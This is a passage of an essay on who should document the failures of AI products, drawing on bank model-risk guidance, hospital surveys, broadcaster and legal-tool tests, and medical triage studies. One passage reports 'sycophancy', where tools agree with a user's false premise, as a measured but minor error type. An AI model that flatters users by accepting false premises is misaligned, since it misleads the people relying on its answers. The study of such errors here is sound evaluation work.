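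Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. This partly addresses the worry that an organisation won't look hard for faults in a product it has just chosen to buy. Effective challenge works best in a bank that can afford a validation team separate from the department that wanted the model.

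The 2026 revision narrowed all this. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if their models expose them to unusual risk. SR 11-7 had no such threshold. The guidance now lets a bank do little more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial. It also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", so its provisions are not requirements in the strict sense, although regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The regulators also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

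Less conspicuously, the section on vendors in the new guidance omits expectations that were in SR 11-7. The earlier guidance called for banks to require evidence from vendors of how they had developed their products, and for vendors to supply test results and state where a product might not work well. A large bank can still insist on such documents in its contract, but it can no longer point to a regulator's expectation when the vendor refuses.

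For general-purpose models, the most important part of the guidance is a footnote that excludes generative AI (models that produce content such as text and images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should determine the controls for them through its own risk management. The guidance would therefore not cover the lender's income reader, but it would cover a conventional model that predicts default from the same applicant's income. The two are hard to separate in practice because the guidance counts the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, so a bank that validates the default model properly has good reason to test the tool that supplies the income figure.

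An opinion piece in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to sort out AI for themselves. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators planned a request for information on generative and agentic AI but had not issued it as of July. For now, American banking offers deployers a well-developed method, but its regulators don't say how to apply it to generative or agentic models. The guidance also doesn't call for banks to share what they find, so two banks can each do the work of finding the same fault in the same product.

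### Duties in developers' usage policies

Developers also assign work to deployers through the usage policies that customers accept. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment, insurance, law and medicine without human review, and from providing tailored legal or medical advice without the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review AI-generated advice and decisions that affect individuals in fields including law, health care, finance and journalism before they go out. The customer must also disclose that it uses AI. These requirements apply only to consumer-facing uses, so they would not cover a tool that only a bank's own analysts see.

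These clauses fit the argument for deployers quite well. A law firm already employs lawyers who can check its briefs, while a developer can't send one to read them all. But a duty to review is much narrower than a duty to document. A doctor can comply with the policy by correcting an examination that the model invented in every third note, without telling the hospital, the vendor or the developer. Neither clause requires the customer to test the model before using it or to count the errors that reviewers find.

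The usage policies make the deployer responsible for checking the model's output, but they don't describe how the model tends to fail, which the deployer would need to know to check efficiently. A policy also can't establish whether a doctor who signs a draft unedited found it correct or was in a hurry.

### Whether deployers have the means

The main practical objection is that most deployers can't do this work. The best figures come from American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used a national survey in which hospitals reported what share of their predictive models someone had evaluated on local data. These are the results for 2024, among hospitals that used predictive AI:

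| Evaluation on local data | At least a few models | All or most models | All or most: hospitals in a multi-hospital system | All or most: independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 76% | 41% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 62% | 31% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 62% | 38% |

The overall figures are better than the objection suggests, and they are improving. In 2023, only 63% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and only 44% had done so for bias. But among independent hospitals, the share that had done so for accuracy fell from 44% to 41%. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias. Only about half of the hospitals responded to the survey, and one person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each. A hospital that had looked at a few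 dozen cases and one that had studied thousands could both answer that they had evaluated a model.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed the same 2024 survey for a slightly wider group of hospitals. About a third of those with predictive models did none of the three kinds of evaluation on most of their models. Of that third, 28% had already connected a large language model to their patient records. A hospital that doesn't evaluate its predictive models is unlikely to evaluate a language model more carefully, though the survey can't confirm this.

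These figures probably overstate how well hospitals could test a general-purpose model. A predictive model might estimate a patient's risk of returning within a month at 30%, and a month later the hospital knows whether the patient came back. With enough patients, the hospital can compare predictions with outcomes automatically. An AI scribe's note has no later outcome to check it against, so a clinician has to compare it with the recording, if the vendor has kept one.

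Hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. The share that had built it into their records system rose from 31.5% to 61% in a year. Scribes were the most common application, used in 73% of hospitals. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from companies other than their records vendor. The paper gives no figures on how many hospitals tested these tools.

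In a much smaller survey by the Center for Connected Medicine at the hospital group UPMC and the research firm KLAS, 92% of 25 health system executives said their organisations evaluated outside AI tools before deployment. Their methods varied a good deal, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. Some ran formal test cases with the vendor and required a manager to sign off. Others ran a short pilot, or compared the tool's output with a person's, for example by having both assign billing codes to the same visit. Only 11 of the 25 had an environment for testing outside products without touching live care, and some said that testing was difficult when the AI was embedded in a vendor's platform. UPMC lists too little money, time and specialised staff among the main barriers to adopting AI. The sample is too small to represent American hospitals, and UPMC has some interest in the subject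 because it has developed its own testing platform. Still, the range of methods suggests that "evaluated" may cover very different practices in the national figures.

In August 2022, California's attorney general opened an inquiry into how health care providers dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the commercial decision tools they used. The office described the results in its letter opposing a change in federal disclosure rules, the same letter that describes the double-booking case. Many of the hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendor had built its model, because the vendor treated that information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this made the results fairer.

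The California Department of Justice doesn't say how many hospitals these findings are based on, and it was arguing for a policy when it published them. The inquiry also concerned bias rather than errors in general, and it began before AI scribes were common in hospitals. The findings do fit the survey evidence that many hospitals lack the access or the staff to test what they buy. A hospital that must produce a failure profile but can't test the product will probably ask the vendor for one and put its own name on it.

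Supporters of deployer-written profiles can reply that the duty to write them could grow with the size of the organisation, as Raman and colleagues propose and as the bank regulators now assume. This would spare a rural hospital an expense it can't afford, but it wouldn't make the hospital's tools any safer. Suppose a scribe records the wrong dose in one note out of 200. A hospital that checks 100 notes has about a 39% chance of seeing the failure at all (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). A large hospital system that checks 3,000 notes can expect to see it 15 times, which is enough to notice which drugs and kinds of conversation cause it. Patients at both face the same risk from the scribe, and the small hospital may have fewer pharmacists to catch the mistake.

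## The case that professional and sector bodies should write it

A hospital too small to detect a rare failure could still learn about it if many hospitals tested the same product and combined their results. A professional or sector body (an association, coalition or standards group that acts for a profession or industry) is an obvious candidate to organise this because it belongs to no single seller or buyer. Supporters also argue that a profession decides what counts as an error in its own work, and that someone independent of the vendors should compare their products.

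Recognising an error can take considerable expertise. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the legal research tool Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A tester who checked only whether the cited cases exist would have passed the answer. Journalists look for different errors. When Radio France asked Google's assistant Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as a news source. The station's journalist recognised the programme and knew why the mistake was serious.

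A developer could hire lawyers and journalists to find such errors, but they would be working for the company whose product they were judging. A professional body also has authority that hired experts lack, because it often writes the standards its members are held to.

A sector body can also compare products once, on behalf of all buyers. A developer tests its own model, usually on questions it has chosen, and a hospital tests the AI scribe it has bought or is about to buy. A buyer choosing between three scribes needs results from the same consultations for all three.

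### Pooling cases

Suppose an AI scribe records a relative's medicine as the patient's own in one of every 2,000 consultations. If a hospital checks 300 notes, the chance that it never sees the failure is (1 − 1/2000)³⁰⁰, or about 86%. If 40 such hospitals check 300 notes each, they check 12,000 between them without any hospital doing extra work, and the chance that all of them miss the failure is (1 − 1/2000)¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%.

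Without pooling, five or six of the 40 hospitals would probably see the failure, most of them only once, and each could dismiss it as a fluke. By pooling their findings, they could expect about six examples, enough to start looking for what those consultations had in common. Six cases would give only a rough frequency, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 5,500 and 1 in 900. But the hospitals would know how many notes they had checked, a figure that databases of reported incidents usually lack.

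The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the hospitals are similar. Suppose instead that the failure happens only with a type of microphone that one hospital in ten uses, and happens there once in 200 consultations. The average rate is the same, but the chance that 40 randomly chosen hospitals all miss it rises to about 4%, because the group may include very few with that microphone. Hospitals that join a testing scheme aren't a random sample either. If none of them sees many patients who speak through an interpreter, pooling their results won't show how the scribe handles interpreters, however many notes they check.

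The hospitals would also have to score notes by the same rules, or the combined total would mean little. Professional bodies already write common rules in other areas.

### Broadcasters test AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), a 113-member alliance of public broadcasters, has come close to producing a failure profile for news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the EBU and the BBC, reports a test of the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters working in 18 countries and 14 languages put 30 questions to the assistants, and asked each one to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The questions came from audience searches and included how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake.

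In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a point of view that the source didn't express. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead a reader.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants had one in 30% to 37%.

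The results also give some idea of when the assistants fail. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the earthquake's death toll, which kept changing, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An editor could use that difference to decide which answers to check most carefully. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC sorts the errors into detailed types, such as crediting a news agency's story to the wrong organisation or answering in an overconfident tone.

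The rates may be different in ordinary use. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had more material than usual. However, asking for one broadcaster's material may have caused sourcing errors that an ordinary question wouldn't. A newsroom that pays for a stronger model may also see different rates.

Public broadcasters also aren't neutral about these products, because they say the products use their content without permission and draw away their audiences. The report calls for regulation as well as presenting results. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, and project teams checked the evidence for every significant issue, so the journalists are unlikely to have favoured one assistant, but they could still have been harsh on all four.

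In an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the larger study. Some of the fall may come from the questions, which the broadcasters had to agree on further in advance for the larger study. As a result, fewer questions covered developing stories, which are difficult for assistants.

The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It still cited the 45% figure at a United Nations side event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which suggests it had no newer results by then. The same article reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news. The EBU and BBC had cited 7% from the 2025 survey.

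### Tests of legal research tools

The best-known tests in law come from outside the profession's own associations. Magesh and colleagues, at Stanford and Yale, wanted to check vendors' claims that their products had largely solved "hallucination", or false output. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had said that its tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". These tools search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model that writes the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

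The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so nobody could suspect them of keeping only the questions that made the tools fail. The questions covered general legal research, differences between jurisdictions or periods, simple facts about cases, and false premises. One false-premise question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached somebody's solar panels. The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if it didn't address the question or gave no citations. A fourth reviewer independently rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original scores 85.4% of the time.

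In spring 2024, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-4, without a legal database, on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI, so among complete answers its hallucination rate was roughly 45%, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw's tool. A vendor reporting its own error rate could choose whichever denominator made its product look better. An outside tester has less reason to do this and can use the same denominator for every product.

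Magesh and colleagues also examined why each tool failed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, while errors in reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of those from Westlaw's tool. Lawyers should therefore have looked for missing sources when using Lexis+ AI and reread the cited sources when using Westlaw's tool, but they couldn't have learned this from an overall error rate. The questions were deliberately difficult, however, and the team doesn't present its rates as estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday legal work.

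Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, organised a newer comparison and published it as *VLAIR* in October 2025. Several large law firms supplied 200 research questions and model answers. Vals discarded one question because of an error, and in July 2025 it put the other 199 to ChatGPT, to three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), and to practising lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

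Accuracy made up 50% of each score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised products, but the specialised products scored six points higher on average for their sources. Scores were an average of 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions.

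The lawyers' score is useful because a firm that rejects an AI tool will have its lawyers do the research instead, and they make mistakes too. But Vals suggests that the lawyers lost some points for giving shorter answers than the reference answers required. The scores aren't failure rates, because an answer could earn partial credit. The test also didn't include finding sources to support a particular argument, which is close to what lawyers were doing when they put invented cases into court filings.

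Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval, and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. Companies that had signed up for legal research in its first study, in February 2025, chose not to appear once Vals moved research into a separate second study. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) lists four vendors in the first study, Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow, none of which is in the second. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one large vendor took part in the second study and then kept its results private. Some companies had complained that scores are out of date after three months.

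That complaint has some merit, but it applies equally to the vendors that stayed in. Artificial Lawyer also suggests that a market leader has more to lose from a comparison, even if it falls only one point short. A vendor that can see its score before deciding whether to publish will tend to withdraw a bad one, so the published scores are probably better than those of the whole market. The published scores also omit LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies whose databases most American lawyers use.

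### Forms and guidance

Other sector bodies have produced forms for vendors or advice for professionals instead of testing products. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a partnership of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. Its "applied model card" is a standard form for describing a health AI product, including its intended use, performance and risks. According to CHAI's documentation, the people completing the card may be developers at a vendor or a health organisation. Fierce Healthcare reported in *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* that the first completed card came from Aidoc, a medical imaging company.

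A common form still helps, because a hospital can compare two cards directly and an empty performance field is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a brochure. The California Department of Justice reports that CHAI introduced the cards in 36 health systems, and that about 90% of the more than 150 members who answered a survey considered AI transparency important. But if a vendor has never tested its scribe on telephone consultations, the form won't supply the missing performance figure, and the coalition's name at the top may lead a hospital to assume that somebody has checked the other entries.

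CHAI keeps completed cards in a public registry. CHAI's *Health AI nutrition label advances* promotes the registry to vendors as access to "a community of potential customers". The prospect of customers encourages vendors to submit cards but gives them little reason to be frank about failures.

The card's scope has also narrowed. CHAI's earlier documentation defined the card's subject as a working system that includes the staff who use it. According to CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, the current version describes an "AI solution" that will become part of such a system. A vendor can complete the narrower card more honestly, because it doesn't know how a given hospital's staff behave, but the card then leaves out whether anyone there would catch an error.

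CHAI has had plans for a national network of laboratories that would test developers' claims. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, and Keith Woeltje said this was as feasible as "building a sandcastle on the beach during a category five hurricane". If such laboratories worked, they would bring CHAI much closer to what the broadcasters did.

In banking, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group, has suggested a label that describes the data behind an AI model and where that data came from. Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*, reports that the idea is starting to catch on. A bank might learn from such a label that a model's data included few records from farmers, and decide to test the model on farmers' loan applications. But the label wouldn't show how often the model got those applications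 wrong.

Bar associations have mostly given advice. Magesh and colleagues note that the California, New York and Florida bars published guidance on using AI safely and ethically in 2023 and 2024, and that by May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers in their courtrooms to disclose or limit their use of AI. They point out that a lawyer can't follow such guidance well without knowing what kinds of errors a tool makes and which tasks it handles badly. Telling lawyers to verify everything is safe advice, but it doesn't help a lawyer who is short of time decide what to verify first.

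These bodies have the standing to define errors, and the broadcasters' toolkit shows that a profession can turn its standards into a usable list. But somebody has to run the product and check its output to find out how often each error occurs. The case is therefore much stronger for sector bodies that test, or commission tests, than for those that only publish a form or an ethics opinion.

### Cost and independence

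Testing of this kind takes a lot of time because experts have to read the answers. If each of the 2,709 answers in the broadcasters' study took 20 minutes to check (an invented figure), the work would take about 900 hours, or a little over three hours for each of the 271 journalists. Most newsrooms can spare that once, but repeating it every few months is harder. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that their method relies too heavily on human reviewers to serve as a regular benchmark.

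Supporters can reply that a shared test costs each member very little. CHAI's *Who we are* lists 218 health systems among its members. If a yearly test of the leading scribes cost $1 million, again an invented figure, each would pay about $4,600, far less than it would spend testing the scribes itself. But hospitals that pay nothing can read published results too, so every hospital has some reason to let the others pay. Restricting the results to members would solve that problem but hurt the small hospitals that most need them.

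Sector bodies are likely to turn to vendors for funding, because vendors have more money and a direct interest in the results. CHAI says 75% of its members come from industry, though its slides also list support from charitable foundations. Vals discloses a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. These ties don't prove that anyone changed a result, and Vals's graders didn't know whose answers they were scoring. The greater danger is in the choices made before scoring, such as which products to include, which tasks to test and whether a vendor may withdraw.

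A sector body can limit that danger by registering its questions in advance, as Magesh and colleagues did, and by publishing a list of vendors that declined or withdrew. It could also take vendors' money only through a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result. These steps wouldn't remove the opposite bias, which arises when a profession feels threatened by the product. Lawyers who bill by the hour, for example, may be biased against a tool that does an hour's research in a minute. A comparison with the profession's own error rate, like the one Vals made, is a reasonable safeguard.

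### How quickly results age

Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in spring 2024 and published the results in a journal in April 2025. They noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing even during the study. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises lawyers to read the results with caution because the tested products appear to be older versions. Lawyers would now be unwise to assume that the 17% or the 33% describes any product on sale.

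The broadcasters were faster, publishing a little over four months after the last test. The delay mattered more for some products than for others. By 16 October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. Gemini, which had done worst, still used the model that was tested, so the result that most needed publicity was still current. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

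One reply is that the kinds of mistakes models make change more slowly than how often they make them. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) takes this approach, focusing on six patterns that recur across studies rather than on exact percentages. One pattern is that tools do worse on questions about places and courts that are less prominent in their training data. In one study, general-purpose models from 2024 hallucinated on 45% of questions set in Los Angeles and 61% of the same questions set in Sydney. A lawyer in Sydney can act on that pattern even if both rates have since fallen.

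The approach is sensible, but patterns need checking too. LLRX also lists "sycophancy", the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken premise, and cites Magesh and colleagues as evidence that it is one of the main types of error. Magesh and colleagues do list it as a cause, but it contributed to at most 6% of the hallucinated answers from any of the three legal tools. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the false premise. A lawyer who relied on LLRX's summary would spend time guarding against one of the rarer problems.

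A sector body could instead keep its questions and run them again after each major release. The questions would have to stay private, which is difficult because submitting them to a vendor's product reveals them to the vendor. Grading would remain the slow part. Magesh and colleagues rejected AI graders for legal work in 2024, but models have improved greatly since then and could now do much of the initial grading. Experts would still have to write the scoring rules and check a sample of the grades, because an AI reviewer's error rate can depend heavily on its instructions, as Fox and colleagues found with scribes.

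The broadcasters instead want developers to publish their own results regularly, by language and market, and they wrote their toolkit partly to help developers recognise and monitor errors. The profession would define the errors and check the developers' figures from time to time, while the developers would do the frequent testing. This is probably the most practical way to keep a profile current, but it weakens the case for sector bodies because developers would produce most of the figures.

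### Access to products

The broadcasters needed no permission, because anyone can question a free chatbot. Products built for professionals are harder to get access to. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was on sale to law firms but not generally available to researchers, and Magesh and colleagues describe access to newer products such as Harvey as even more restricted. They had to paste their questions into the legal tools by hand, which is one reason they used only 202. Some contracts also forbid customers from publishing tests. Sector bodies therefore find it harder to test the specialised products that professionals pay for than the general chatbots they are told not to rely on.

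Access to the finished product also doesn't always reveal the cause of a failure. When the answers from Lexis+ AI changed during the study, Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the underlying model had changed or the vendor had altered its own software. A sector body in the same position could warn lawyers about the failure but not tell them whether other products built on the same model were likely to share it.

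A body whose members buy the product has some leverage that a university lacks. It could draft a standard contract term allowing independent testing and publication, which each hospital or law firm could insist on when it renewed its licence. A vendor would refuse one small firm that asked for this, but would find it harder to refuse if most of its large customers did. In health care, though, CHAI would be drafting that term for hospitals to use against companies that make up most of its membership.

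## Do failures found in the model predict failures in use?

If a model failed in the same ways wherever people used it, one failure profile from its developer could serve every hospital, bank and newsroom. But if most failures come from the product around the model, the people using it or the cases they bring, a hospital that relied on that profile would misjudge its own risk. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested models alone, inside products and with users.

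### Chatbots alone and with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford experiment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios as if they had the symptoms. The team randomly assigned them to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

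The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

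In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because people didn't know what to mention. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Even when a relevant condition came up, people left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only a third of these were right, so people had to choose among them without medical knowledge.

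Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The team then replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did badly on different scenarios than people did. A developer that ran both tests on GPT-4o would still not have known which scenarios would go wrong.

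All three models are now old. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since corrected some of the problems. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026) cites OpenAI data indicating that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That could well help with missing information. In seven of the 16 conversations that began with incomplete information, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Follow-up questions would help less when people get the right answer and don't use it. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

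The participants were also members of the public, and professionals may do better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right and those without got 32.4%. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis. But Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. A developer that tests its model with one kind of user therefore can't assume the same result with another.

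### A health product and similar models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested its advice on how urgently patients need care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%, it recommended less urgent care than the doctors had (under-triage).

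The 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each condition, one case gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood results. When the team tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of them in 128 responses.

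OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The test did require a single letter as the answer and ruled out clarifying questions. But Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the product was unlikely to do better with ordinary users, because they would describe their symptoms less completely than a clinician would.

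In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six models without a health product around them. The models were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the original instructions, 81.8% of their answers fell within the range the doctors had accepted. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same versions, so the models' average would have predicted the product's overall score to within two percentage points.

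It would have been a much poorer guide to individual failures, as the four emergency cases show:

| Emergency case | Six models: under-triaged | ChatGPT Health: under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 8 of 12 | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 0 of 12 | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 12 | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 0 of 12 | 5 of 16 |

A developer that had tested its model on asthma symptoms would have had good reason to warn vendors about those symptoms, but no reason to warn them about asthma with measurements. The columns aren't quite comparable, because the figures for ChatGPT Health include all 16 versions of each case. On the single version that both teams used, ChatGPT Health missed only the asthma case with measurements, while the six models made errors only on the asthma case without measurements. The product may also have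 run on a model other than these six. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, only after Ramaswamy and colleagues published.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested OpenAI's objection. They rewrote the cases as messages from patients and let the models answer in their own words. Under-triage on the four emergency cases rose from 17% to 50%. The rate was 21% when the models received the same messages but had to answer with a single letter. Every under-triaged answer in the models' own words was classified as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Most of these answers came from the two cases without measurements, where the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, say, a blood sugar reading was high. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers judged both safe. The doctor also disagreed with the original study that the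 asthma cases required the emergency department.

OpenAI therefore has a point that the 52% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT Health endangers people. But the experiment doesn't show that the product was safe either. The models never received the patient's next message, and the experiment didn't measure what a patient would have done with advice that depended on a blood test. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that many people would have handled such advice badly.

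The answer format affects how a model performs, and the vendor chooses the format, which is a problem for anyone writing a single profile of the model. One vendor might have the model send a triage code to a nurse's screen, and another might have it write a paragraph to the patient. In a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Both Claude models recommended it every time in either format. A developer could test several formats and publish each result, but it couldn't cover every vendor's instructions to the model. In a preliminary test by the same team, adding instructions to reason like a frontline clinician changed accuracy by several points.

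Some failures probably occur only in the product. ChatGPT Health could display a banner with a crisis line to people who mentioned suicidal thoughts. For one patient, Ramaswamy and colleagues saw the banner in all 16 responses when the case gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Across 14 cases of this kind, the banner appeared in only four. Testing the model without the banner could not have revealed this inconsistency.

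*The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* also reports both shared and product-specific errors, in a comparison of OpenEvidence, a specialised product for clinicians, with two general chatbots. OpenEvidence got 70% of 20 cases right, compared with 80% for ChatGPT and 75% for Gemini. All three under-triaged the same patient and recommended overly urgent care for the same three others, while OpenEvidence alone under-triaged one more. With 20 cases, five percentage points is one patient, so the ranking means little. The shared mistakes are more informative, since a warning about them would have been useful to buyers of any of the three.

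### One error rate in two deployments

Like the two law firms with the same research tool, two hospitals with the same model can let through different shares of its errors. Suppose the model gives nurses the wrong triage advice in 4% of telephone calls. If nurses catch half of the errors at the first hospital and a tenth at the second, errors go uncaught in 4% × (1 − 0.5) = 2% of calls at the first and 4% × (1 − 0.1) = 3.6% at the second. The second hospital could reach 2% if its nurses also caught half of the errors. If they still caught only a tenth, the developer would have to cut the model's error rate from 4% to about 2.2% to get the same result.

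The 4% also depends on which patients call. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test of ChatGPT-5.5 on 150 questions about breathing problems. The model under-triaged 4 of the 50 high-risk cases (8%) and 3 of the other 100 (3%). If a fifth of a hospital's callers are high-risk, the expected under-triage rate is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 3%, or 4%. If three-fifths are high-risk, it is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 3%, or 6%. If nurses at a hospital with the second mix catch a tenth of the errors, 5.4% of callers would still be under-triaged. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because four errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%.

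People who favour a single profile by the developer can reasonably reply that the developer could publish the 8% and the 3% separately, and each hospital could weight them by its own mix of patients. This would work if the developer had grouped the cases by the features that affect the failure rate, and if the rate for each type of case were the same everywhere. Such a breakdown can reveal large differences. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health was wrong in 7% of responses when the patient needed a doctor within weeks, but in 65% when the patient could safely stay at home.

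How often a model fails also depends on the task. In tests on real medical records from several centres, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that DeepSeek-R1 was right 97.7% of the time when it extracted facts from a record, 85% when it drew inferences and 64% when it made a diagnosis. A hospital that used it to find dates and test results would encounter errors much less often than one that used it for diagnosis.

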